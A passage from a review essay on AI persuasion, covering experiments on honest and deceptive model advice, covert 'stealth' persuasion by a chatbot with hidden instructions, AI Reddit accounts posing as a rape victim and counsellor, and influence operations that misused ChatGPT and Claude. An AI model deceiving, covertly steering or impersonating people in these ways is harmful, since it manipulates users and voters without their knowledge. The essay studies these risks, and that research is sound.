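| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Humans paid for success | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. For DeepSeek, the figures were 8.3 and 17.5. Deception therefore seems to have had the larger effect, but accuracy also had further to fall than to rise. Quiz takers on their own got about 30% of the first quiz's questions wrong, so honest persuasion could raise accuracy by at most about 30 points, while deception could lower it by up to 70. Claude corrected the equivalent of 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 22% of the right ones. Honest persuasion had the larger effect by that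 measure, and neither measure is obviously the correct one.

The comparison with humans is firmer. When Claude promoted a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human did. For right answers, Claude led by only 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek also beat humans at promoting wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%) but had no clear lead at promoting right ones. However, the human persuaders in the DeepSeek comparison came from the first experiment, so that comparison was not randomised.

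Claude's influence declined during the quiz, mostly when it argued for wrong answers. Its success in promoting them fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers did not clearly fall. People followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while a model argued against it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For DeepSeek, the figures were 57.4% and 67.0%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Part of the drop may occur because people who know more answers will both catch more errors and follow less advice.

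### Knowing enough to resist

Prior knowledge may explain why some tests find that true claims persuade people more than false ones, while others don't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An adviser then discussed five of the questions with each person, arguing for an assigned answer. Across four experiments, models arguing against a person's answer were more successful when they argued for the correct answer than for a wrong one. The difference was about 1 percentage point when the person had been 50% confident and about 17 points when the person had been 90% confident.

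Nearly all of that came from people who were confidently right. The models talked an estimated 82% of people out of a correct answer when they held it with 50% confidence, but 60% when they held it with 90% confidence. People who were confidently wrong changed their answers almost as often as people who were wrong but less sure. This analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, which included only people who were unsure.

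Some false answers were also hard to defend. A sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-ten size on day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it gave up its assigned position in 54% of conversations. Anyone can follow that calculation step by step, which isn't true of most claims about what a government did in secret.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a model that is always wrong. After four wrong answers in a row, GPT-4.5 persuaded 61% of people on a fifth question, even though they had seen the correct answer each time. It persuaded 89% of people who had not seen the correct answers, about the same as the 90% for a model that had always been right. The groups with and without this feedback came from separate experiments, but a third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. In that experiment, the fifth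 question was one that people had confidently got right, and the always-wrong model talked 21% of them out of their answer with feedback and 48% without.

Even people who discovered that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making honest errors or deliberately deceiving them. They rated the two explanations as about equally likely (5.7 out of 7 for honest error and 5.9 for deception), although the model had instructions to mislead them.

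### Lying and piling up claims

Models can make false claims without being told to deceive. In the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models argued for ordinary policy positions, mostly with no instruction to lie, and an automated check rated 19% of their claims inaccurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

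| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model choosing the Llama models' replies | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Llama models trained on persuasive dialogues | +0.3 pp, not significant | +4.9 pp |
| Largest Llama model told to fabricate information | −0.7 pp, not significant | −2.5 pp |

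The instruction to give information, which was the most persuasive on average, also reduced accuracy. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The last row of the table suggests that false claims are a by-product and not the cause of persuasion. Telling the model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. However, the instruction to fabricate added few false claims, so the test can't show how persuasive a model that lied freely and skilfully would be. A plausible explanation for the errors is that a model uses well-supported facts first and then, when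 pressed for more, produces doubtful claims.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the model to be accurate hardly reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation (from 12.6 to 12.0) or the effect of arguing against a theory. Being accurate seems to reduce persuasiveness only slightly when the facts support the conclusion.

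An invented fact and a careless error look the same to Ben, but evaluators need a different test for each. A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories could still make many errors while arguing for a tram, and a test that only measures whether the model follows dishonest instructions would miss them.

Ben probably wouldn't notice either kind. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

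### Could persuasive models leave people better informed?

Stafford thinks the fear of a manipulation machine is overdone. People have been able to fill books with lies for centuries, and nobody concludes that books can persuade any reader of any claim. A model's claims also have to compete with those of opponents, journalists, fact-checkers and friends. Stafford argues that this competition favours whoever has the better case over time.

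People may well end up knowing more if an accurate model replaces a misleading leaflet or a badly informed neighbour. Models corrected false beliefs as effectively as they spread them, and the corrections produced more of the very large changes in belief. Honest help from Claude improved quiz scores more than honest help from people did. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made a false statement in 5% of conversations when arguing for a true answer, compared with 35% for human persuaders.

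For the argument to hold, the models must first be accurate, or at least more accurate than whatever they replace. In the *Levers* experiments, the conditions designed for maximum persuasion produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A person would hear about 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 false ones instead of 0.9. Whether they end up better informed depends on whether they can absorb so many claims, which ones they remember, and whether the true ones give a fair picture.

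Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that give bad evidence, but they first have to find out that the evidence is bad. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the always-wrong adviser lost its influence only when people saw the correct answers. Quiz takers learned from errors they could recognise themselves, but people often consult a model because they don't know the answer. Losing trust would also do little to stop a deceptive campaign that can return under another name.

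Finally, the opposing case has to reach the same people. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked on participants who were required to sit through them. But Ben may hear only one side before he votes on the tram, and he won't learn its real cost until it has been built.

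## From survey answers to actions and everyday use

What a chatbot leads Ben to believe about the tram changes nothing in the town until he votes, signs a petition or persuades a neighbour. He also has to talk to the chatbot in the first place and still hold the belief on polling day. An effect that looks large in a survey can shrink at each of these steps.

### Do people act on it?

In September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had models chat with UK adults for about seven minutes each and try to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. They instructed the models not to reveal this aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Across the two experiments, 14,779 people took part.

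| What people did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Sent charity money to the petition's sponsor and not elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Gave from their own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus, about 8 pence | Not tested |
| Clicked a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not tested |

These are real actions, but they take little effort, and the researchers caution that the results may not extend to actions like getting vaccinated. They also reviewed earlier trials that counted signatures and found that the AI's effects were similar to or larger than those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. This comparison is loose because the earlier trials varied widely.

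How much a version of the AI changed attitudes was only weakly related to how much it increased petition signing. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instruction. Across those 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

Correlations across so few conditions are very uncertain. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval is about −0.48 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The strategies also raised signatures by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict.

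A direct comparison between instructions is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. Their effects on signatures were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 points respectively. Choosing the information instruction because it did better on an attitude test would therefore not have produced more signatures.

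The two effects may come from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense. Ana already wants the tram but has never got round to telling the council, so a chatbot could get her to sign without changing her mind. A safety test that measures only attitudes would count that conversation as a failed attempt at persuasion.

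### How long does it last?

Most persuasion experiments ask for people's views within minutes of the conversation. A few have gone back later.

| Experiment | Persuader | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude | 0.363 points on a five-point scale | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three-minute video | 0.349 points | 0.196 after five weeks | 56% |
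| *Levers* | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Varied by condition | After one month | 36–42% |
| Comparison with experts | Several AIs | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp after a median of ten months | 14% |
| Comparison with experts | Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp after a median of ten months | 5% |

The last two rows come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whom AIs, laypeople, debaters and canvassers had tried to persuade, and 2,782 of them rated the same policy positions again. The AIs still had a small but detectable effect (0.4 to 3.3 points), while the humans had no detectable effect. The AIs' lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

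The effect of a conversation does not seem to fade at a steady rate. The *Levers* experiments found that roughly 60% of it was lost in the first month. If the remaining effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The actual figure was 14%, so most of the loss probably comes early and a small remainder lasts. However, the experiments used different people and issues, so measuring how the effect fades would properly require asking the same people several times.

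The part of the effect that remained after ten months is also evidence against the suspicion that people in these experiments move the slider to please the researcher. Someone who did that would have little reason to give the same answer so much later.

The effect on donations did not last in the same way. When people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising contest, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

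How much the fading matters depends on how long before the vote the conversation takes place. If Ben talks to the chatbot the evening before, the immediate effect is the relevant one. A campaign that starts a year early would have to contact voters repeatedly, and a survey with one long conversation doesn't measure the effect of repeated contact.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

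In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. A company could try the same thing more discreetly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

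The researchers built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end one of them had a single conversation openly devoted to changing their view of basic income.

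| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect. The effect of the overt conversation was about ten times as large.

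One reason is that many people never received the message. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home page, which brought the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

To estimate the effect on those who did receive it, one can divide:

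effect per exposed person = effect on the whole group ÷ share exposed

Dividing 0.034 by the 60% exposed gives about 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136), because they divide by 51 percentage points. They count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, among people who completed the final survey. Theirs is the better estimate. Both calculations make the plausible assumption that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who had no such conversation.

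The overt conversation was still more than five times as effective as that. So a factor of about two in the tenfold gap comes from people missing the message, and the other factor of five comes from the message being weak.

The same models could persuade people when they discussed the subject openly. In a separate experiment, overt chats about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. During the first four weeks of the main study, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be positive about social media for half of them. This shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

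A passing remark is a much smaller dose than an overt chat. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing probably contributed too, because people answered the survey minutes after the overt chat but often weeks after a stealthy remark. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14. That comparison is not randomised, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.

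Participants who heard the chatbot's case more often were not persuaded more. The third whose earlier conversations had given the chatbot the most openings heard its case 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the bottom third. Even the higher figure is fewer than two remarks in eight weeks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of hearing the same argument every day.

Stealth participants were also somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. The hidden instruction reduced their willingness to recommend the chatbot by 0.11 standard deviations, about three times its effect on opinions of basic income. They did not use the chatbot any less during the study, but they were being paid to use it.

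Several features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few Americans have fixed views on basic income, it comes up in conversation more naturally than abortion or immigration, and participants were paid to chat, unlike ordinary users. Other features probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the prompt. A company could also use post-training, which had a large effect in the *Levers* experiments.

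### Strangers on Reddit

A deceptive campaign would more often use its model on strangers who think they are talking to a person. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gives the accounts' success rates.

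| Who replied | Share of replies that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the poster's guessed age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13 to 25) |
| AI with only the post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| AI trained on replies that had won deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human users | 3% (2 to 3) |

In controlled experiments, tailoring added almost nothing, and training a model to imitate successful arguments didn't make it more persuasive. The differences between the three versions of the AI match both results, though here the training seems to have made the model less persuasive.

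The gap between AI and people is harder to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three versions of the AI, but not between AI and humans. Human replies came from anyone who chose to write one, while another model picked each AI reply as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 of the 1,061. If none of the missing posts had led to a delta and each version lost the same share of posts, the AI's rates would fall to between 4% and 8%, which is still above the human rate but no longer three to six times as high.

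A fuller analysis will not settle this either, because the team abandoned the study after a public backlash. The abstract was written while the accounts were still posting, and no journal has published the results.

People objected to the lack of consent and the lying. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the researchers had used a model to guess people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts. According to Linch, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the abstract, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but this check evidently allowed an invented rape. Participants in the conspiracy experiments received a warning beforehand and a correction within minutes, whereas the Zurich team planned to inform the forum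 only after the study ended.

Linch argues that the study's dishonesty makes it more realistic, since real manipulators won't be honest either. The persuader was realistic in this way, but the audience was unusual. Everyone who posted had asked strangers to change their mind and was waiting to read the answers, while most campaigns have to pay to find such people.

### What a persuaded voter costs

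The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen and colleagues used the same division to estimate what persuasion by AI would cost. In simplified form,

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded

In their first experiment, a chat with Claude and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, nearly eight people have to take part for each one persuaded. Their estimate of $100 per persuaded voter for traditional campaigning therefore works out to about $13 for each person who takes in the message. Their estimate for a chatbot, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter ($74 at the upper end in the 2025 preprint), works out to between $6 and $10 per conversation. These calculations are only rough, because the researchers ran a simulation with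 more inputs.

Despite the lower cost estimate for chatbots, the researchers concluded that traditional methods are much easier to scale. A campaign can buy airtime and show an advert to a million people who don't have to do anything. In the chatbot experiments, a typical participant typed about 90 words over four messages. Some voters will do that for a small inducement, but after reaching them, a campaign must persuade less willing people to chat, presumably at a higher price. The estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter is therefore better read as the price of persuading the first voters than as the price at large scale.

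Better models only partly reduce the price. In newer experiments by three of the same researchers, chatbots shifted people's views on the tuition policy about one and a half times as far as an advert did. If recruiting people cost the same as before, that would lower the estimate to roughly $32 to $50, but it would not increase the number of voters willing to talk.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

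The American midterm elections of November 2026 let campaigns test how many voters would talk to a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text with thousands of voters a day, using material the campaign has approved. They record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, was one of the candidates who used them, although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

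A Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells such texting, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. These figures are consistent if "conversation" means one of the longer exchanges, since the first set of percentages implies 12,500 to 50,000 of them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports, citing CBS News, that one campaign had a reply rate of only 1.7%.

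If 25,000 people had a proper conversation and each was as open to persuasion as the participants in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, then at 13 points the firm would have changed about 3,250 minds for all its clients combined by sending 2.5 million texts. This estimate is probably too high, because voters are harder to move on candidates than on tuition fees, and the people who answer a campaign's text may already be supporters. But the petition experiments suggest that chatbots are best at getting supporters to act, so a campaign might do better using them to find volunteers or raise turnout than to win converts.

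Some of the resistance has little to do with AI. A voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed" and that she had no idea who was on the other end. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the sender is a bot. A disclosure like this did not weaken persuasion in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, but the participants were paid and could not delete the text unread, as voters can.

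### How much do experiments overstate real influence?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Study participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser has to speak before the door closes. Participants also tend not to hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

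Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than predicted in key races. Tadepalli adds that the state-backed campaigns exposed so far have rarely found a real audience.

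The election result is weak evidence. The experiments tested nine-minute arguments with a chatbot, so the failure of an advert with AI-made pictures wouldn't contradict them. There was also no control group. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of half a point in either direction. The midterms do show that nothing enormous happened, which counts against the most alarming predictions but little else. The reply rates are better evidence because they measure the step that the experiments leave out.

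The stealth experiment supports Simon most strongly. It randomised ordinary use, on an issue chosen to make persuasion easy, and found a tenth of the usual effect. Discussing their own results, Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Ben Tappin to make the related point that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness. A mediocre post that reaches a million people will therefore usually have more effect than a brilliant one that reaches a thousand.

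Linch thinks that experiments also underestimate what models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits. As evidence, Linch compares the Reddit accounts, which ranked at the 98th percentile of users, with GPT-4o in an OpenAI test. Contractors in that test rated the model's arguments, written for the same kind of post, at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The comparison is loose because the first figure is based on a count of deltas and the second on ratings. The point is still plausible, given how much people came to trust a hidden AI over a week of texting.

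Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. Suppose half of a country's voters used a chatbot that raised its users' support for a proposal by 1 percentage point, the estimate from the stealth experiment. Overall support would rise by half a point and the margin between the two sides would shift by 1 point, enough to decide a very close referendum. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But the uncertainty interval around their estimate includes zero, and they expect a smaller effect on subjects that people already argue about.

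The strongest reply is that some people raise politics with chatbots themselves. A chatbot's owner doesn't have to buy their attention or steer the conversation, and the chatbot can answer at the same length as in the overt chats that worked so well. These conversations are a small share of the total. In Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections and voting, and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Politics, policy and social issues in the broadest sense made up 5.75%. The total is so large that even a small share is many conversations, but the people who start them are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change.

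The stealth experiment did not test this case, because its chatbot pushed a single subject that users seldom mentioned. A company that slanted every political answer a little would reach far more people, but every answer would also contain evidence of the slant, which anyone could find by asking several chatbots the same question.

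## What influence campaigns have done with language models

A company that slants its own chatbot already has an audience, but someone running a deceptive campaign usually has to find one while hiding who is behind the messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of operators they caught using their models for such campaigns. These accounts help check whether the abilities measured in experiments lead to actual influence.

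### The argument for concern

In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues asked how language models might change who runs influence campaigns, how they run them and what they publish. They expected models to help with long propaganda articles as well as short posts, because a convincing article takes time and expertise to write. The worry that grew out of this work has three steps:

1. A model gives an operator believable identities, plentiful text, arguments tailored to the reader and the ability to hold a conversation.
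2. What the operator produces reaches the intended audience.
3. That audience changes its views or behaviour.

A campaign fails to persuade people if any step fails. Most experiments don't test reach. Exposed campaigns provide some evidence about reach, but almost none about whether they changed people's views.

Daniel Schroeder and colleagues extended the argument in *Science* in 2026, warning of "swarms" of AI agents, models that can act on their own, for instance by posting and replying. Each agent would keep a stable identity, remember past exchanges and coordinate with the others. Ben might dismiss every one of forty such shopkeepers and still come away thinking that most of the town wants the tram. In this version of the argument, it is enough for him to misjudge what other people think, even if no single message persuades him.

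### How far the campaigns spread

Investigators often describe a campaign's reach with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and comes from the Brookings Institution. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns. OpenAI exposed the fake Israel-based institute that copied real scholarship in August, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added a Russian and an Iranian campaign in October. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more cases, all involving Claude. The table shows the campaigns that the two companies rated.

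| Category | What it means | Campaigns exposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Chinese comments on US technology and tariffs; fake grassroots tweets in Kenya |
| Two | Spreads on one platform, or appears on several without reaching real communities | Invented news sites run from France; an election platform for Malaysia; an Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Reaches real communities on several platforms | The false institute; Iranian state propaganda bodies; fake news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates |
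| Four | Moves into other media, such as newspapers or radio | Iranian articles under false names; Russian propaganda on radio in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Prominent people pass it on | The Russian "Dark Clark" campaign in Latin America |
| Six | Leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Nine of these twelve campaigns are in Category Three or lower. Johnson (2026) reports the two October ratings in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* and adds that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two.

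The categories leave room for different interpretations. In an earlier case, OpenAI described Category Two as activity on several platforms with "little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared their content". The Bangladeshi campaign would fit that description, since Anthropic found no evidence that it had reached a wider audience, but Anthropic put it in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms.

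The Central African campaign is in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. But the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded that station in 2017, so the campaign was partly using its own side's outlet. Local news outlets also carried the material, which is closer to the usual meaning of breakout.

The scale also measures how far a story spreads, not whether people believe it. A false story that a million people see and laugh at can rank above one that convinces a thousand.

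### What "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT for

The operators of "Dark Clark", the first campaign that OpenAI has placed in Category Five, mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content, so the campaign seems to support the argument less strongly than its category suggests.

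The operators also appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its leader, Mia Clark, was invented. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators hired real researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The employees produced most of its original content, apparently in good faith and without knowing that their employer was Russian.

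A language model could have written sixty articles in an afternoon. The operators may have paid people because they wanted things a model couldn't supply, such as local contacts and staff who could attend meetings. Employees who believe their employer is genuine also don't have to pretend. Or the operators may have been following their usual practice.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips, and that some of this material later spread on the internet. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. A person could have written that script in a few minutes, whether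 or not ChatGPT did.

In another episode, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction may help explain the Category Five rating. But the trick depended on fooling some schools and then some journalists, and little on a model's ability to argue with thousands of people at once.

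OpenAI concluded that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The rating therefore shows that a campaign using a model spread widely, but the model may not have been the cause.

Other operators also used models for office work. Anthropic found that the operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend which employees to keep or fire. Iranian state bodies used it for planning documents that would otherwise have required an office of staff. The Internet Research Agency had whole departments for such support work, so the savings could be considerable. Experiments on persuasion would not measure them.

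### Borrowed authority

The false institute in OpenAI's August case, the International Burke Institute, shows a similar division of labour. ChatGPT mainly wrote social media posts promoting the institute's website. The articles on the website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies. The website also listed famous academics as its experts. One woman on the list learned that the institute was using her name only when Fortune (2026) contacted her, and others had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the accusation that it is not a legitimate think tank.

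The operation's posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three and considered its audience less significant than its apparatus, which the operators could have expanded later. That worry is reasonable, but a website full of copied papers is easy to discredit once someone searches for the originals.

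The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", is better evidence that a model can help an operator gain credibility. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped make the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

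This is close to what Goldstein and colleagues expected of long articles. But a hundred articles in fifteen months is fewer than two a week, which one human writer could manage, so the model probably contributed fluent English rather than volume. Not every article had to get past an editor, since one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website, where staff don't review posts before publication.

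The same operators used ChatGPT to produce batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the commenting Category Two and the articles Category Four. Because the operators and the model were the same, much of the difference probably came from where the text appeared. This isn't a controlled comparison, because an article can also make a fuller case than a comment. Still, OpenAI finds that, across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed, those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

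Publishing an article in an outlet doesn't guarantee readers either. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is only how many people might have seen an article. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

### Thousands of articles and few readers

Anthropic traced one of the largest campaigns of 2026 by volume, though not one of the most successful, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The campaign published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and hundreds of fake accounts on X promoted them. The same story could lean left on one site and right on another. Anthropic suspects that the agency was serving paying clients, at least one of whom had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda.

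LKM published about ninety times as many articles as the invented Iranian journalists did, but most of the articles Anthropic identified got little observable engagement, and the campaign stayed in Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience, so the sites might have done better with more time. Still, the case shows that publishing many articles doesn't by itself bring readers.

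Short comments fared no better. In the campaign that OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The operators linked to genuine news stories, and many Americans share the concern, so the deception was about who was speaking. OpenAI gave this campaign no separate rating but found no evidence of meaningful breakout. Joining an existing argument makes a fake comment more believable, but the comment is then one of a great many on the same subject.

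OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on data centres. It also believes that the other Chinese campaign it exposed in June belonged to a network that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. These are reasons to treat OpenAI's view of the posts' political importance more cautiously than its description of what the accounts did, but not to doubt that the posts existed.

Morgan Wack and colleagues, whose study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia was mentioned earlier, also tested whether the site's articles became less persuasive as its output grew. In a survey experiment, the articles it published after adopting AI were about as persuasive as the older ones. This is good evidence that models supply plentiful text without making it less persuasive, but it isn't evidence that the site reached a larger audience. Other changes at the site, such as a larger budget,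 could also explain part of the growth in output.

A separate working paper by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, also called *Generative propaganda*, studied Taiwan and India and found that deception was not the main reason people used AI. Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. People who defend Taiwan against propaganda saw deception as part of a wider effort to make certain stories look more common than they were. AI mainly made work more efficient, for example across languages, and also helped creators avoid detection. The Taiwanese concern resembles the one about swarms, since both involve a false picture of what people are talking about.

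### Tailoring, conversation and groups of agents

Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, described a commercial service that ran political personas for its clients. The 2026 cases included a more ambitious product, an election platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty, and controlled about a thousand fake accounts.

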